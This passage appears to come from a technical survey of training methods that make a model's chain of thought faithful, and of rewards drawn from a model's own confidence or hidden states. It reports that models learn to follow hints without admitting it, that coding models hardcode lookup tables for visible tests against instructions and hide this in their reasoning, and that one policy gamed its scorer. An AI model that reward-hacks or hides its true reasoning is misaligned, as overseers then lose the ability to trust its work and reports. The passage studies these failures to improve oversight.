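The most drastic way to stop a model from bypassing its reasoning is to hide the question when it answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model reads a question, writes a chain of thought of limited length, and then has to predict the answer from the chain of thought alone. The title refers to Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Viteri's later proposal for a model that chooses its own reading order builds on this work.

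The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{ans}\mid \text{CoT}) - \ln \pi'(\text{ans}\mid \text{CoT}')$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi'$ is the frozen copy, and each predicts the correct answer from a chain of thought it wrote itself. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after one chain of thought and 0.3 after another, and the frozen copy gives it 0.15, the rewards are $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

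The frozen copy matters less than it appears to in the formula. Each training batch contains many chains of thought for one question, and a single baseline lowers all their rewards by the same amount. The baseline cancels out when training subtracts the batch average, as GRPO does.

In ordinary GRPO the reward is a fixed number. Viteri and colleagues use a reward that depends on the parameters being trained, so they also let gradient flow through it. The usual policy-gradient term makes useful chains of thought more probable, and the gradient through the reward makes the model better at predicting the answer from a given chain of thought. A penalty discourages the model from drifting from the original model when it writes the chain of thought.

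The changes are easy to see in arithmetic. Before training, a Llama model listed all the numbers and then gave an incorrect total. Afterwards, it added them one at a time and wrote out each running sum.

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the method with a similar one in which the model could still see the question while answering:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Question visible | Question hidden |
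|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (school word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 points on MMLU. The gains over the starting model are less informative. The starting model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

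Viteri and colleagues also damaged the chains of thought, for example by deleting parts or replacing characters. The probability of the right continuation fell further for models trained with the question hidden than for models trained with it visible. On Wikipedia text, the extra drop was at most about 0.9 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. This confirms that the answer depends on the reasoning, but the set-up nearly guarantees that result, since a model that can't see the question has nothing else to go on.

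In principle, the model could work out the answer silently and hide it in the wording of its written reasoning, or encode the whole question there in a private code. Viteri and colleagues expect the drift penalty to discourage such codes. They also argue that a model can't solve a hard problem just by reading the question, so it has to work through the problem in the chain of thought. As a check, they gave Llama's chains of thought to other models. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that could hardly decode a sophisticated cipher, predicted the answers better when it had them.

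This is good evidence against secret codes, but weaker evidence that the text describes the reasoning. A chain of thought that ends by stating the answer would also help GPT-2 predict it, whatever came before. The argument about hard problems doesn't apply to the professor's hint, because a model can read 341 in the prompt without doing any arithmetic. It could then write "the answer is 341" and predict the answer perfectly with the question hidden. Viteri and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They aim for reasoning that is enough to produce the answer, which they call informativeness, rather than a full record of the computation.

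The protection also lasts only as long as the question stays hidden. If a developer trains a model this way and then lets it see the question while answering, the model can again answer directly from the question without relying on the written reasoning, though the training may have made it less likely to do so.

### Rewarding tokens the answer needs

AtManRL leaves the question visible and tries to reward saliency directly. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Höth and colleagues start from a finished response and weaken attention to its whole chain of thought by adding −0.4 to the attention scores of those tokens. They then train this mask by gradient descent to make the correct answer probable again. The tokens whose scores are restored are the ones the answer depended on. AtMan, the analysis tool behind the method, suppresses one token at a time instead.

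Subtracting 0.4 from a score multiplies its exponential by about 0.67. If a head gave 60% of its attention to the chain of thought and 40% to the prompt, the chain of thought's share would fall to about 50%. This is a small change in one head, but the effects add up over many layers.

Dividing the trained mask $H$ by its starting value $c = -0.4$ gives a number for each token. It is 1 if the token is still suppressed and 0 if the mask has fully restored it. Suppose a chain of thought has five tokens and training ends with this mask:

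| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask $H$ | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| $H/c$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first token was needed, the fourth was partly needed, and the other three were not needed. The average of $H/c$ is 0.65, compared with 1 if no token had been needed.

The paper adds $H/c$ to the reward with a positive sign, so the reward as printed is highest for reasoning that the answer doesn't need, which is the opposite of what the method is for. A reward based on $1 - H/c$ would have the intended effect, giving this example 0.35 and the useless chain of thought 0.

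The training results suggest that the mistake is only in the printed formula. With the sign as printed, a policy could raise its reward by padding its reasoning with irrelevant tokens, so responses should have become longer. But when Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and MMLU, its reasoning was 44% shorter than the baseline's on one and 46% shorter on the other, at similar accuracy.

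Shorter reasoning takes less compute, but this first version didn't test whether it was also more faithful. Nor does the result show that saliency rose in a useful sense, because deleting irrelevant tokens is enough to raise the average. If 20 tokens out of 100 matter to the answer, the average token has a saliency of 0.2. Deleting 50 of the irrelevant ones raises this to 0.4, although the answer still depends on the same 20 tokens. An ordinary length penalty might have the same effect, and Nie and colleagues had already used attention to shorten reasoning as a goal in itself.

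### Comparing responses of similar length

Höth and colleagues later revised the paper to address this. The new abstract, as copied on the research directory OpenTrain AI, states that both saliency and faithfulness depend strongly on the length of the reasoning. They therefore trained a series of models with length penalties of different strengths, which shows how much saliency and faithfulness a penalty alone can achieve at each length. AtManRL has to exceed those levels for reasoning of the same length.

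Suppose that, after a mistake is injected into their reasoning, models trained only with a length penalty change their answer 40% of the time when they write 100 tokens and 30% of the time when they write 200. Linear interpolation gives 35% at 150 tokens. If a model trained with AtManRL writes 150 tokens and changes its answer 39% of the time, the fair estimate of AtManRL's benefit is 4 percentage points. Comparing it with the 200-token model would overstate the benefit as 9 points.

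The revision covers three small models, one each from the Phi-4, Granite 3.3 and Qwen2.5 families, with two to four billion parameters. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, it uses QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell what information is missing, and ProofWriter, which tests logical deduction. AtManRL was 3.9–4.0 points above the curve in saliency, which Höth and colleagues measured by injecting mistakes into the reasoning, and 5.7–7.7 points above it in faithfulness, measured by how often the reasoning mentioned an injected hint. Its accuracy matched that of baselines with responses of similar length.

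These gains are modest, and the abstract doesn't report uncertainties or results for each model. But the design is much better than the first version's. The hint test also measures something the method did not reward, so the gain there can't come simply from training on the test.

The method also changed in two ways. The mask now selects tokens that restore the model's own answer, whereas the first version selected tokens crucial to the correct answer. The difference matters when the model is wrong. If it answers 341 and the correct answer is 314, a mask that restores 314 selects tokens the model should have used, but those tokens may not have influenced the answer it gave.

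The second change is to compute separate advantages for correctness and saliency. Suppose four rollouts have correctness rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and saliency rewards of 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the rewards first gives advantages of about +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18, so correctness dominates. Computing the advantages separately and then adding them gives +2, 0, 0 and −2. A salient wrong answer now gets the same advantage as a less salient correct one, unless the saliency advantage has a smaller weight. Separate advantages make the balance easier to set, but the weights still have to be chosen.

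Injecting mistakes has another problem as a test of saliency, which is that a good reasoner may notice the mistake, correct it and reach the same answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models are mostly robust to such interventions, although their reasoning efficiency is considerably affected. An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the model ignored its reasoning or that it read it carefully. Error correction may also explain part of the effect of length, since a longer chain of thought leaves more room for it. Viteri and colleagues describe fragile reasoning as a goal. Fragility has some appeal for monitoring, but a developer would not normally want a model that carries every mistake through to its answer.

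### Measuring where the answer comes from

Jia and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of how information flows from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$. They require three properties:

- Sufficiency means that the chain of thought determines the answer, so that the uncertainty $H(A\mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing to what the chain of thought already tells about the answer. In symbols, the conditional mutual information $I(P;A\mid C)$ is close to zero.
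- Necessity means that changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

The professor's hint violates completeness because someone who reads only the original reasoning would predict 314 and would need the prompt to learn that the answer is 341.

To measure sufficiency, they give the chain of thought to a separate reference model and compute the entropy of its answer. This entropy can be low even when the reasoning doesn't support the original model's answer. For example, if the reasoning points clearly to 314 but the original model answered 341, the entropy will still be low. The probability that the reference model assigns to the answer actually given would better measure whether the reasoning supports it.

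For the other two properties, they block attention and measure how the answer distribution changes:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$$

KL-DE, for "direct effect", is high when the answer depends on direct access to the prompt. KL-Nec is high when it depends on access to the chain of thought. Suppose a model normally assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer 341 and 0.1 to 314. Blocking the prompt changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, and blocking the chain of thought changes them to 0.5 each. KL-DE is then about 0.23 and KL-Nec about 0.37.

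The final pair of metrics uses gradients. For every token $t$, $g_t$ is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the token's input vector, and

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t\in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t\in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

where the sums below the line run over the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. If the gradients add up to 3 on the prompt, 6 on the reasoning and 1 on the answer, Grad-DE is 3/10 = 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 6/10 = 0.6. A lower Grad-DE and a higher Grad-Nec are supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning.

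The Grad-DE and Grad-Nec shares are not independent evidence, because they and the answer's share add up to 1. If the answer's share stays at 0.1, a fall in Grad-DE means an equal rise in Grad-Nec.

The gradient shares also depend on length. Suppose the prompt has 30 tokens, the reasoning 60 and the answer 10, and every token has a gradient of 0.1. The totals are again 3, 6 and 1, although the answer is no more sensitive to a reasoning token than to a prompt token. With 120 reasoning tokens at the same gradient, Grad-Nec would rise from 0.6 to 12/16 = 0.75. AtManRL's average saliency has the opposite bias, since filler lowers it. Jia and colleagues do not adjust the gradient shares for length, so a comparison between two models should at least report how much each one writes.

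### A metric that ranked two models the wrong way

Jia and colleagues tested their metrics on the two models from the start of this section. Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints more often, so it should score as more faithful on a good metric. It did on the entropy and gradient metrics. KL-Nec also showed a statistically significant difference, but in the wrong direction, since removing the chain of thought changed Qwen's answers less than the other model's.

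One likely reason is that removing the reasoning leaves the hint in place. A model that can get the answer from the hint will still give it, even if it relied on its reasoning when that was available. A version of the metric that uses a reference model is even harder to interpret, because it measures whether the reference model needs the chain of thought, not whether the original model used it.

KL-DE is unreliable when a model is nearly certain of its answer, which is common after reinforcement learning. Suppose two models switch to another answer when the prompt is blocked. The first is 90% sure of its answer before and after, and the second is 99.9% sure. Their KL-DE values are about 1.8 and 6.9, although the models behave the same way. On one trained model, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the answer but did not consistently rise or fall as entropy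 increased, while Grad-DE varied much more smoothly. They use the gradient metrics as their main measures from then on.

This is sensible, but the support for the gradient metrics is thin. A metric unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time. The two models also differ in size, in training and probably in how much they write. Gradients have known limits too, because they describe how the answer responds to a tiny change in a token's vector, not to replacing the token with another. Jia and colleagues call their metrics diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

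### Blocking the shortcut during the update

The same view of information flow leads to four training changes, all of which affect only the update. The policy generates rollouts normally, and GRPO scores them with the same reward and computes the advantages as before.

The update mask prevents answer tokens from attending to prompt tokens while the training software recomputes the answer tokens' probabilities. The update then can't strengthen a direct link between the answer and the prompt. A drawback is that the model wrote the response without this mask, so the recomputed probabilities can differ from the original ones. If a token had a probability of 0.30 at sampling time and has 0.15 with the prompt blocked, its probability ratio is 0.5 instead of 1 before any learning has happened.

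The gradient mask avoids this by leaving the attention weights alone and blocking only the gradient through the same links. It replaces each attention score $z_{ij}$ with

$$\tilde z_{ij} = \mathrm{sg}(G_{ij}\,z_{ij}) + (1 - G_{ij})\,z_{ij}$$

where $G_{ij}$ is 1 if answer token $i$ attends to prompt token $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps a value but stops its gradient. The numbers are the same as in ordinary training, but the update can't adjust those scores directly.

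The third change, which Jia and colleagues call CoT Gradient, updates the model's weights using only the gradient contributions from reasoning tokens. Normally, a weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from every token the model processes. Suppose a layer with a single weight receives inputs of 2 at a prompt token, 3 at a reasoning token and 1 at an answer token, and the gradients at its outputs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The weight's gradient would normally be 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0, but CoT Gradient keeps only the reasoning token's product, 0.6. The answer's loss still affects the update, because attention carries its gradient back to the reasoning tokens. But the contributions at the answer tokens can no longer directly train the model to copy a hint.

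FACT, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, disturbs the prompt instead. It first finds out in which direction each number in the prompt's vectors would have to move to raise the loss:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$$

It then moves every number by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction and computes the update on the disturbed prompt. If a vector is (1.00, −0.50), the gradient is (0.8, −0.02) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the disturbed vector is (1.05, −0.55). This disturbance harms a policy that relies on details of the prompt more than one that relies on its reasoning.

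The two masks need the full attention scores, so they don't work with flash attention and take too much memory on long texts. CoT Gradient and FACT avoid this but need some extra computation.

### Hints, lookup tables and mathematics

The first test used arithmetic problems with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could earn 75% of the reward without calculating. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters learned to do this under ordinary GRPO. It followed wrong hints more often as training went on, while the hint seldom appeared in its reasoning.

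All four interventions made the hint appear much more often. Most still ended near 75% accuracy, so they exposed the shortcut without removing it. CoT Gradient outperformed the other three and ordinary GRPO on problems with a wrong hint, which suggests that it also made the model calculate more.

The count of hint mentions may be too high, because it includes any chain of thought that contains the hinted number. When the hint is right, a correct calculation that doesn't use the hint contains that number too. Jia and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how much each change shifted the answer distribution. Their score is the shift from changing the reasoning minus the shift from changing the prompt, divided by the sum of the two. For example, shifts of 0.6 and 0.2 give (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = +0.5. A negative score means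 that the prompt matters more.

Under ordinary GRPO, this measure grew more negative during training. With CoT Gradient and both masks, it stayed near zero or above. FACT also improved on ordinary GRPO, but less consistently. A result near zero still means that the hint in the prompt affected the answer about as much as the number in the reasoning did, so the interventions didn't remove the prompt's direct influence.

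In the second test, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended only on tests that the model could see, so it could cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected output for each visible input. The models learned to do this with every method. Almost all programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% of the smaller model's programs passed the hidden ones. In one example, the prompt included an instruction not to hardcode the test inputs, yet all four trained versions shown in the paper hardcoded them.

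With ordinary GRPO, the reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table. It contained generic remarks about debugging, and in the example it repeated the same kind of edge case eleven times. The gradient mask failed in the same way, although it had helped in arithmetic. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT each made the reasoning reveal the lookup table much more often, with CoT Gradient the most consistent. The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

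The main measure counts a lookup table as disclosed if the reasoning also contains its code. In the example from the model trained with FACT, the model writes in its reasoning that the program reads its dimensions incorrectly, introduces a corrected version, and then writes out the table. A programmer reading this would see the trick at once, but the text describes it as a repair. Jia and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut, with similar results. By that measure, CoT Gradient came close to full disclosure on programs that cheated.

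The third test checked whether the effect carries over to a situation not included in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, and added wrong hints only when testing it on 1,000 further problems. The two masks needed too much memory for responses of up to 10,000 tokens, so the test compared only GRPO and CoT Gradient.

The GRPO and CoT Gradient models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. When the GRPO model followed a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint less and less often as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the share of hint-following responses that explicitly acknowledged the hint stayed stable, and the share with a looser, implicit mention reached about 90%.

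The share of explicit mentions is more informative than the share of implicit ones. If an implicit mention only requires the hinted number, as it did in arithmetic, a response that follows a hint counts as one just by stating its final answer. Still, this is the strongest of the three results. Training did not reward the model for mentioning hints and included no hints, so the change can't be a habit learned from prompts that contain them. Jia and colleagues have not yet tested larger models, longer tasks or subtler shortcuts.

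### Whether reasoning that determines the answer explains it

A chain of thought consisting only of "341" satisfies all three properties from the information-flow framework, even though it explains nothing. It determines the answer, it leaves nothing for the prompt to add, and changing it would change the answer. Completeness in this sense requires the reasoning to contain everything about the answer, but not everything about why the model chose it. The model with the false carry passes for the same reason. The professor's influence enters the reasoning as a wrong sum and reaches the answer only through that text.

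Information can also pass through the reasoning without appearing in the text. The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt, but reasoning tokens still attend to it, and their hidden states can hold information that the words at those positions don't express. For example, the hidden state at the word "therefore" could carry the number 341 to the answer. KL-DE would not detect this if its mask blocks only direct attention from the answer to the prompt. Markovian training prevents it, because the model processes the chain of thought again without the hidden states it computed while the question was visible. Grad-DE should detect it, since the gradient includes every path from the prompt's input vectors to the answer. So it is encouraging that CoT Gradient lowered Grad-DE in arithmetic, code repair and mathematics, though the doubts about length still apply.

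The written reasoning also has to be readable to people. Viteri and colleagues showed that other language models can use the trained reasoning, but text that helps a model predict an answer need not help a person understand it. AtManRL's shorter reasoning might be easier to read because it has less filler, or harder because it leaves out steps that only a human reader needs. Neither version of the AtManRL abstract mentions a test with people.

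To test whether the reasoning explains the answer, researchers could show it to people and ask them to predict what the model would answer if part of the prompt were different. People can predict that the model will answer differently without the hint if they read that it trusted the professor, but not if they read only the false carry. According to Jia and colleagues, Hase and Potts already train models on a similar principle, by rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's behaviour under changed inputs. Their method needs that simulator in the training loop. The four interventions need no second model and leave the reward unchanged, so a developer could combine them with Hase and Potts's method.

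## Rewards read from confidence and hidden states

Every method in the last section needed a known answer or a set of tests to score the policy. Many tasks have neither, and checking each response by hand would be too expensive. The reward could instead come from the model itself. Its output probabilities measure its confidence in each token, and its hidden states can contain information that doesn't appear in the text, such as signs that a claim is probably false. Training can then use these signals to select which responses to reinforce.

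### Measuring confidence

Low entropy means that the model is confident about the next token, so a simple confidence reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the negative of its average entropy:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution, which would give every token in the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ the same probability:

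$$r_{\text{certainty}} = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}\ln\big(|\mathcal V|\;\pi_\theta(j\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03 and a self-certainty of 0.07. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39 and a self-certainty of 0.93, so the second case scores higher on both rewards. Changing the last two probabilities to 0.099 and 0.001 lowers the entropy only slightly, to 0.33, but more than doubles the self-certainty, to 2.01. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so with a real vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens or more, nearly all of it comes from how low a probability the model assigns to tokens it would never choose.

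A third reward averages the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Majority voting samples several responses to a problem and rewards those that agree with the most common answer. It uses only the text, so it is not strictly an internal signal, but it also measures how strongly the model favours an answer. None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right.

### Training on self-certainty alone

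In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) present Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the only reward. The policy generates seven responses to each problem, and GRPO turns their self-certainty scores into advantages. The scores are detached, so no gradient flows through them. Training collapsed when the researchers instead used self-certainty directly as a loss.

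They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared Intuitor with GRPO, which had the right answers:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% | 32.8% | 31.5% |
| 1.5B | Intuitor | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% | 29.6% | 31.0% |
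| 3B | None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% | 37.7% |
| 3B | GRPO | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 40.3% |
| 3B | Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% | 37.9% |

The first two benchmarks test mathematics, and the next two test programming. Zhao and colleagues say that Intuitor matches GRPO in mathematics, though its scores are 2.4 to 3.6 points lower. The larger model did better with Intuitor than with GRPO on both programming benchmarks, which neither method used for training.

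The smaller model rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school word problems without being given any right answers in training. Much of that gain must come from learning to respond to chat-format prompts at all, because the untrained model mostly answered them with repetitive nonsense. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test that kept its own prompt format, Intuitor raised the smaller model's score by only 1.3 points, from 29.7%. It raised the larger model's score by 0.2 points, compared with 2.6 for GRPO.

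After ten training steps, the larger model trained with Intuitor scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, ahead of GRPO at the same point. By the end of training, Intuitor's scores had fallen slightly on both benchmarks, while GRPO's had risen by 6.8 and 4.0 points. The confidence reward apparently improved the model's mathematics very early in training and then stopped helping.

In another experiment, a frozen copy of the original model measured the self-certainty of the policy's responses. After about 100 steps, the policy had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This easy text raised the average confidence, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy scored its own responses.

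### Why a confident error earns the reward

Suppose a problem's right answer is 314, but three of the policy's five responses end in 341 and only two end in 314. The policy's self-certainty is 14.2 for each wrong response and 14.0 for each right one. With self-certainty as the reward, GRPO gives the wrong responses an advantage of +0.82 and the right ones −1.22. An answer check that accepted 341 and rejected 314 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the size of the gap.

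Repeating the update makes the preference stronger. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work this out for majority voting with a drift penalty of strength $\kappa$. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best policy for the current reward gives it

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\kappa}}{p\,e^{1/\kappa} + 1 - p}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ and an initial probability of 60% for 341, the first round raises this probability to 80%, the second to 92% and the third to 97%. (A real update moves only part of the way in each round.) The average reward rises while the chance of the right answer, 314, falls from 40% to 3%. If the policy had instead started with a 60% probability for 314, the same process would have raised the chance of the right answer to 97%. He and colleagues prove that, as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches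 100%. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards above, and call the effect sharpening.

They tested it by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with the log-probability reward. For 22 of the problems, training strengthened whatever answer the model already favoured, right or wrong. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

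Training on six problems where the most confident response was usually wrong still helped the model solve two other problems. However, these were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the earlier test, so they were already known to be easy to correct. In a larger test, He et al. trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and scores on two competition benchmarks still rose. The model can't have learned correct solutions from those answers, so it must have learned something else, perhaps a more useful response format.

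### Gains that reverse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found direct evidence for the format explanation. They trained three small Qwen models that had no instruction training, using self-certainty and the two other probability-based rewards. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting point. For a 3-billion-parameter model, they counted right answers on MATH500 whether or not the answer was in the required format:

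| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in another format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A test that accepts only the required format would show a gain of 28 answers by step 20, although the model solved two fewer problems. By step 40, the model had lost 30 right answers. The paper prints a total of 235 for step 40, but its entries add up to 261, so two totals are probably swapped.

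Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait" tend to appear where the model is uncertain, and rewarding confidence made them rarer. In one model, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps. Losing these words may give the model fewer chances to change course. ATTNPO also made them rarer, yet accuracy rose, but it used a verifiable reward, which made it possible to distinguish needless doubts from useful ones.

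Models that already had instruction training gained little. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of an instruction-trained model with those of its counterpart without that training. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-trained model improved, but a blend with 20% hardly did. The blends that improved also started with higher entropy, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. The format explanation fits the result equally well, because a model that already answers in the right format has nothing to gain from learning it.

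He and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 17,000 competition-style problems. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with the right answers, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts, and almost every setting eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

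Training failed in different ways depending on the reward formula. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003, so shorter responses get higher rewards. Rewards that average over tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly.

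High initial entropy seems to make both the early gain and the later collapse more likely. A Qwen model without further training started with useful rewards, but almost none were useful by step 200. A version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 started with lower entropy, and more than 80% of its rewards were still correct.

He and colleagues propose using this to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their test measures the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from reinforcement learning with known answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The seven values form two groups, 14 to 22 steps and 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect one difference between two kinds of model. The test also needs known answers to check whether rewards are correct,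 although He and colleagues say it does not.

### Why more problems make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that training with majority voting failed when they used more problems, although more training data usually reduces overfitting. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and all the runs with 512 problems collapsed, while none with 32 did. They think a small set lets the model memorize individual answers without changing its general behaviour, and suggest limiting the method to small sets, such as the 40 problems of a single test.

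Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation. In the extreme form of collapse, the model gives the same answer to every problem, so something must be connecting the problems. Ding's simplified model gives each problem two possible answers and writes the preference between them as

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone and $v$ is shared by all the problems. In a language model, $v$ might be a general liking for a certain number or format. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ collects the signal from all of them. A larger set therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before each problem has settled on its own answer. Collapse starts at about

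$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial shared bias and $a$ is the initial confidence. $F$ is the average update towards the majority answer and $F^*$ is its peak value. With three samples per problem, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred answer, and the peak comes at about 79%.

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a model that starts out 62% sure of its preferred answers takes about 900 problems to collapse. One that starts at 73% takes about 8,000. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts both numbers to a quarter. When initial confidence is above 79%, a shared bias shrinks from the start.

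Ding confirmed these relationships in simulations and then trained a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The numerical predictions ranked runs by risk of collapse, but they were no better at predicting the outcome than assuming every run would collapse. Ding did not test a full language model, so it is still unclear whether the formula explains the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

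A simpler remedy is to remove the wrong rewards. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared three versions of GRPO, which used rewards based on true answers, majority answers, and majority answers with the wrong ones masked. With majority answers, performance rose early and then fell rapidly. Masking the wrong ones kept training stable, so reinforcing errors is a main cause of the collapse. But masking requires knowing which answers are wrong, and the paper proposes acquiring true answers for selected problems. Confidence could then reduce the need for labels but not eliminate it.

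### Scoring corrections with a frozen copy

Hidden states hold much more information than confidence, which summarizes a probability distribution in one number. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can read out one chosen property. RED scored partial responses using a reward model's hidden states. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), which instead reads the hidden states of the model being improved.

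Their aim is to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking each one on the web during training is expensive. So they pay for this checking once and train probes to imitate it. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT answered questions from a set of about 20,000 that invite long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the claims, searched the web and labelled each claim. It also judged attempts to repair the false ones. These labels trained four probes:

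| Probe | What it estimates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Finding claims |
| Classification | The probability that a claim is a hallucination | Flagging claims |
| Correction | The probability that a correction repairs the claim | Reward |
| Retraction | The probability that a retraction properly withdraws it | Reward |

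Suppose the policy writes that a composer was born in 1873, and the classification probe flags the date. In a separate context, the policy then chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short response. The reward for a correction or a retraction is a product:

$$r = r_{\text{legible}}\cdot r_{\text{on topic}}\cdot p_{\text{probe}}$$

The original Gemma scores the first two factors from the text. The last is the score from the correction or retraction probe, depending on which the policy chose. With factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.4. Since one low factor lowers the whole product, nonsense that happens to score well on the probe gets a low reward. A further term keeps corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40, because retracting is easier and the policy might otherwise mostly retract.

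During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. The policy can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states, because the probes never see them. It can still look for text that misleads the frozen copy, as the policy did in the self-certainty experiment when it appended solved problems. The two judged factors offer some protection against that. (Whether developers should use interpretability tools in training at all is a separate dispute.)

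### What the reduction in hallucinations consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained policy, used together with its probes, is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model. In this setup, the method generates 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim and uses the best one. Training made the policy itself hallucinate only 10% less, and repairing individual claims contributed another 13 points.

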